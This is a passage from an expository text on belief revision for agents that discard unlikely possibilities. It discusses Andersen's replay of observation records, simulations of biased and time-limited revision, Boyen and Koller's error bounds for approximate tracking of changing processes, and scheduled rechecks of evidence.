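### What a complete record adds

Unlike conditioning, Andersen's method also deletes worlds that merely seem unlikely. These extra deletions don't change what an agent believes if its observations only reveal fixed facts. Andersen doesn't state this result, but the argument for it is short.

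Suppose the agent's percepts are accurate, and it applies each percept before restricting its model. Its first restriction keeps the top levels of the plausibility order. A percept may remove some of the remaining worlds, but the others stay in the same order, and the next restriction again cuts only from the bottom. The worlds left at the end are therefore the top portion of all the worlds that fit the agent's history. If any are left, they include the most plausible world that fits the history, which is the one conditioning would select. If none are left, the agent replays its record with other restriction sequences until one leaves some worlds, and the same reasoning applies to that sequence.

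At degree 0, the caretaker begins with only u₁ in his model. When he sees Tom, the model becomes empty. He then replays both sightings, trying one sequence after another until the sixth, [2, 1, 0], leaves him with u₃. He believes the truth as soon as a full-tracking agent would, but keeping his model small requires extra computation.

This depends on the caretaker keeping the sighting of Mia. If he had deleted it as soon as it fitted his beliefs, he would have had only the sighting of Tom to replay, and he would have settled on u₂, as he did under minimal revision. A discarding agent that shortens its record can therefore suffer from inductive amnesia too. But when the facts are fixed and the observations are reliable, the record needn't keep growing. The caretaker only has to note once that he has seen Mia, however often she unlocks the door.

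The argument fails when events change the facts, because the product update can then reorder the agent's worlds. When thieves might have taken the bicycle on Monday or Tuesday, the full-tracking agent believed they took it on Monday, while the discarding agent believed they took it on Tuesday. The two agents will always disagree unless later evidence bears on the date.

The argument also fails if a percept is false. If the agent then treats every percept as certain when it replays the record, it may find no sequence that works, however many worlds it restores. The agent could instead replay the record with lexicographic revision, which needs the whole ranking during the replay but tolerates occasional errors.

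### Guessing under a time limit

In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) used simulations to measure how often these methods reach the truth when an agent revises in a biased way or runs short of resources. Each series had 200 random tests. Each test had about five worlds and twelve possible observations, with the true world and the plausibility order chosen at random. The data sequence was two to four items longer than the number of possible observations. Without bias, conditioning found the truth in 94% to 98% of tests, lexicographic revision in 97% to 99%, and minimal revision in 77% to 82%.

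Papadamos and Gierasimczuk attribute the failures of the two universal methods to random tests that no method could solve. The random orders may also have contributed, since a caretaker who ranks u₃ first cannot learn that only Mia has a key. With accurate data, conditioning and lexicographic revision should always lead to the same beliefs, so the small gap between them is no reason to prefer either.

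The simulations tested three biases, including confirmation bias and framing bias. An agent with confirmation bias ignores evidence against a favoured belief until it has received that evidence a required number of times, between one and five in the simulations. It can still learn if its stream repeats every observation endlessly. An agent with framing bias reads an observation as more specific than it is, and may therefore rule out the truth. A discarding agent does something similar when it learns φ and keeps only the most plausible φ-worlds, because it then behaves as if it had learned something more specific than φ.

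Anchoring bias comes closest to discarding. When several worlds tie as most plausible, the agent picks one at random and, under conditioning, deletes all the others. In one example, the first observation rules out the agent's favourite world and leaves two tied, one of which is the truth. An unbiased agent waits for a later observation to separate them. The biased agent picks immediately, with an even chance of being right, and if it picks wrong it never reaches the truth. Had it kept its starting model and a record of its observations, it could have corrected a wrong guess when the later observation arrived.

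In the tests with limited resources, each agent started with a budget between 0 and 100, which halved at every revision, and stopped when the budget fell below 1. An agent could therefore revise at most seven times, though the sequence contained fourteen or more observations. Under this limit, the anchoring-biased methods did better than the unbiased ones, most clearly for minimal revision. With unlimited resources, the biased methods generally did worse, though anchored minimal revision was again an exception.

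This is some evidence that an agent short of time should commit itself. But the scoring favours guessing, because an agent that correctly narrows the possibilities to two fails the test, while one that then picks one of them at random passes half the time. The tests also involved about five worlds, too few for an agent to need to discard any, and the biased agents could not recover what they had deleted.

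### When change wears away old errors

An agent that monitors a changing world cannot settle on one answer for good, and can at best keep its errors small. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove that random change can help by reducing the effect of old errors.

They measure the error of an approximate belief ψ, when the exact belief would be φ, by the relative entropy

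D(φ‖ψ) = Σ φ(s) ln(φ(s)/ψ(s)), summed over all states s

This is zero when the two beliefs agree. How quickly errors fade depends on the "mixing rate" γ of the process. For any two different starting states, each possible next state has two probabilities, one from each starting state. Adding up the smaller of the two across all next states gives a total for that pair, and γ is the lowest total for any pair.

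Suppose a light that is on has a 10% chance of switching off each minute, and a light that is off has a 10% chance of switching on. The mixing rate γ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Boyen and Koller prove that one step of the process multiplies the error by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.8 here. If the exact probability that the light is on is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 0.5, the error is about 0.37. A minute later, the exact probability is 0.82, the estimate is still 0.5, and the error is about 0.22.

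If the agent simplifies its beliefs at every step and adds at most ε to the error each time, the old errors shrink while new ones arrive. The expected total is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.2, the expected error stays at or below 0.05 however long the agent runs. This is an average over the evidence the agent might receive, so an unlikely sequence of evidence can still produce a much larger error for a while.

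Boyen and Koller tested the idea on a model of motorway traffic with ten linked variables. Their program stored separate beliefs about two groups of five variables and treated the groups as independent, rather than storing a probability for every combination. Each step took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. Over 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007, peaked at 0.065, and showed no sign of growing. On a model of a water purification plant, the program ran 31 times faster than exact calculation, with an average error of 0.006 over 3,000 steps.

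The error depended heavily on how the program grouped the variables. In another comparison on the traffic model, the two groups of five gave an average error of 0.0006, while three groups chosen without regard to the links between variables gave 0.13. The guarantee was very loose, because the calculated lower bound on the mixing rate for the two groups of five was 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow an error 25 million times as large as the one added at each step.

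Boyen and Koller's program drops connections between variables, but it never gives zero probability to a state that its updated beliefs allowed. An agent that discards worlds does give such states zero probability, and when φ(s) is positive and ψ(s) is zero, the formula divides by zero and the error is infinite. Boyen and Koller don't discuss this case, but their definition implies that the guarantee doesn't cover outright discarding.

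The exclusion matters in practice, as the changing light shows. Suppose an agent believes that the light is off and discards "on", and the sensor, which is right 80% of the time, then reports "on" every minute. Since the light may have changed, the agent's model gives "on" a probability of 0.1 before each report and about 0.31 after it. "Off" is still more probable, so the agent discards "on" again, and the evidence never builds up. The agent will still believe that the light is off even after a thousand such reports. An agent that kept the 0.31 would reach about 0.68 after the second report.

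The guarantee also requires a world that mixes. If the facts never change, γ is zero and there is no bound. For example, if a stolen bicycle will never be returned, an agent that wrongly believes it was not stolen needs evidence and a way to use it, because the passage of time will not make that belief true.

### Making discarding harmless in the long run

A discarding agent needs both a record of what it has observed and a search that can reach every world. Andersen's replay provides such a search for the worlds in the starting model, and HyperPlay provides one for game histories if its sketched proof holds. A random generator can also be good enough. If every attempt has at least a 1% chance of producing the true world, independently of the others, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row is at most about 5%, and it falls towards zero with more attempts.

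An agent that searches this way may not satisfy every postulate. Thielscher's sampling agent violates Vacuity because it can give up a belief when it learns something compatible with that belief. It still reaches the truth if the facts are fixed, it checks new worlds against its whole record, and accurate evidence eventually rules out every world except the true one, since its sample must then shrink to that world. The caretaker who revised minimally satisfied all the postulates but did not reach the truth.

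If evidence can count against a world without contradicting it, the agent also needs a trigger for reconsidering besides the empty model. In Andersen's hidden-coin example, the agent that ignored a hint has a complete record and a search that could restore tails, but it may never use them. The hardest part of the problem is therefore noticing an error that doesn't empty the model.

Rechecking the evidence on a schedule would be enough for the agent to reach the truth about fixed facts. Suppose that after 1, 2, 4, 8 observations and so on, the agent uses its whole record to work out how probable each world is, and keeps the most probable one. It can take the worlds one at a time and remember only the most probable so far, so each check needs little memory. If an agent that tracked every world would eventually find the true world most probable and never change its mind again, the next scheduled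 check after that point will restore the true world, and all later checks will confirm it. The checks together take only about twice as long as the last one. But each check must still go through every world, and an error that begins just after observation 1,024 may last until observation 2,048.

An alarm based on ε, the probability the agent discarded, catches every silent error and can go off sooner. False alarms become rarer if the agent recalculates ε at each check. For instance, after the false alarm over 21 reports that the light was off, the check shows that ε has fallen from 0.01 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the agent then restarts its count, the next alarm goes off after another 152 such reports.

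These arguments establish long-run correctness when the facts are fixed, the truth is on a finite list of worlds, and the evidence would lead an agent that tracks every world to the truth. When the facts change, it is only a conjecture that a discarding agent with a good record and regular checks would keep its errors within bounds. Boyen and Koller's theorem doesn't cover an agent that gives the truth zero probability between checks, and Andersen's procedure has not yet been proved sound. A designer could bring discarding closer to the theorem's conditions by giving each deleted world a small probability and storing only the total. The error would then be finite, but proving a bound would still require showing that each round of deletion adds only a little error.
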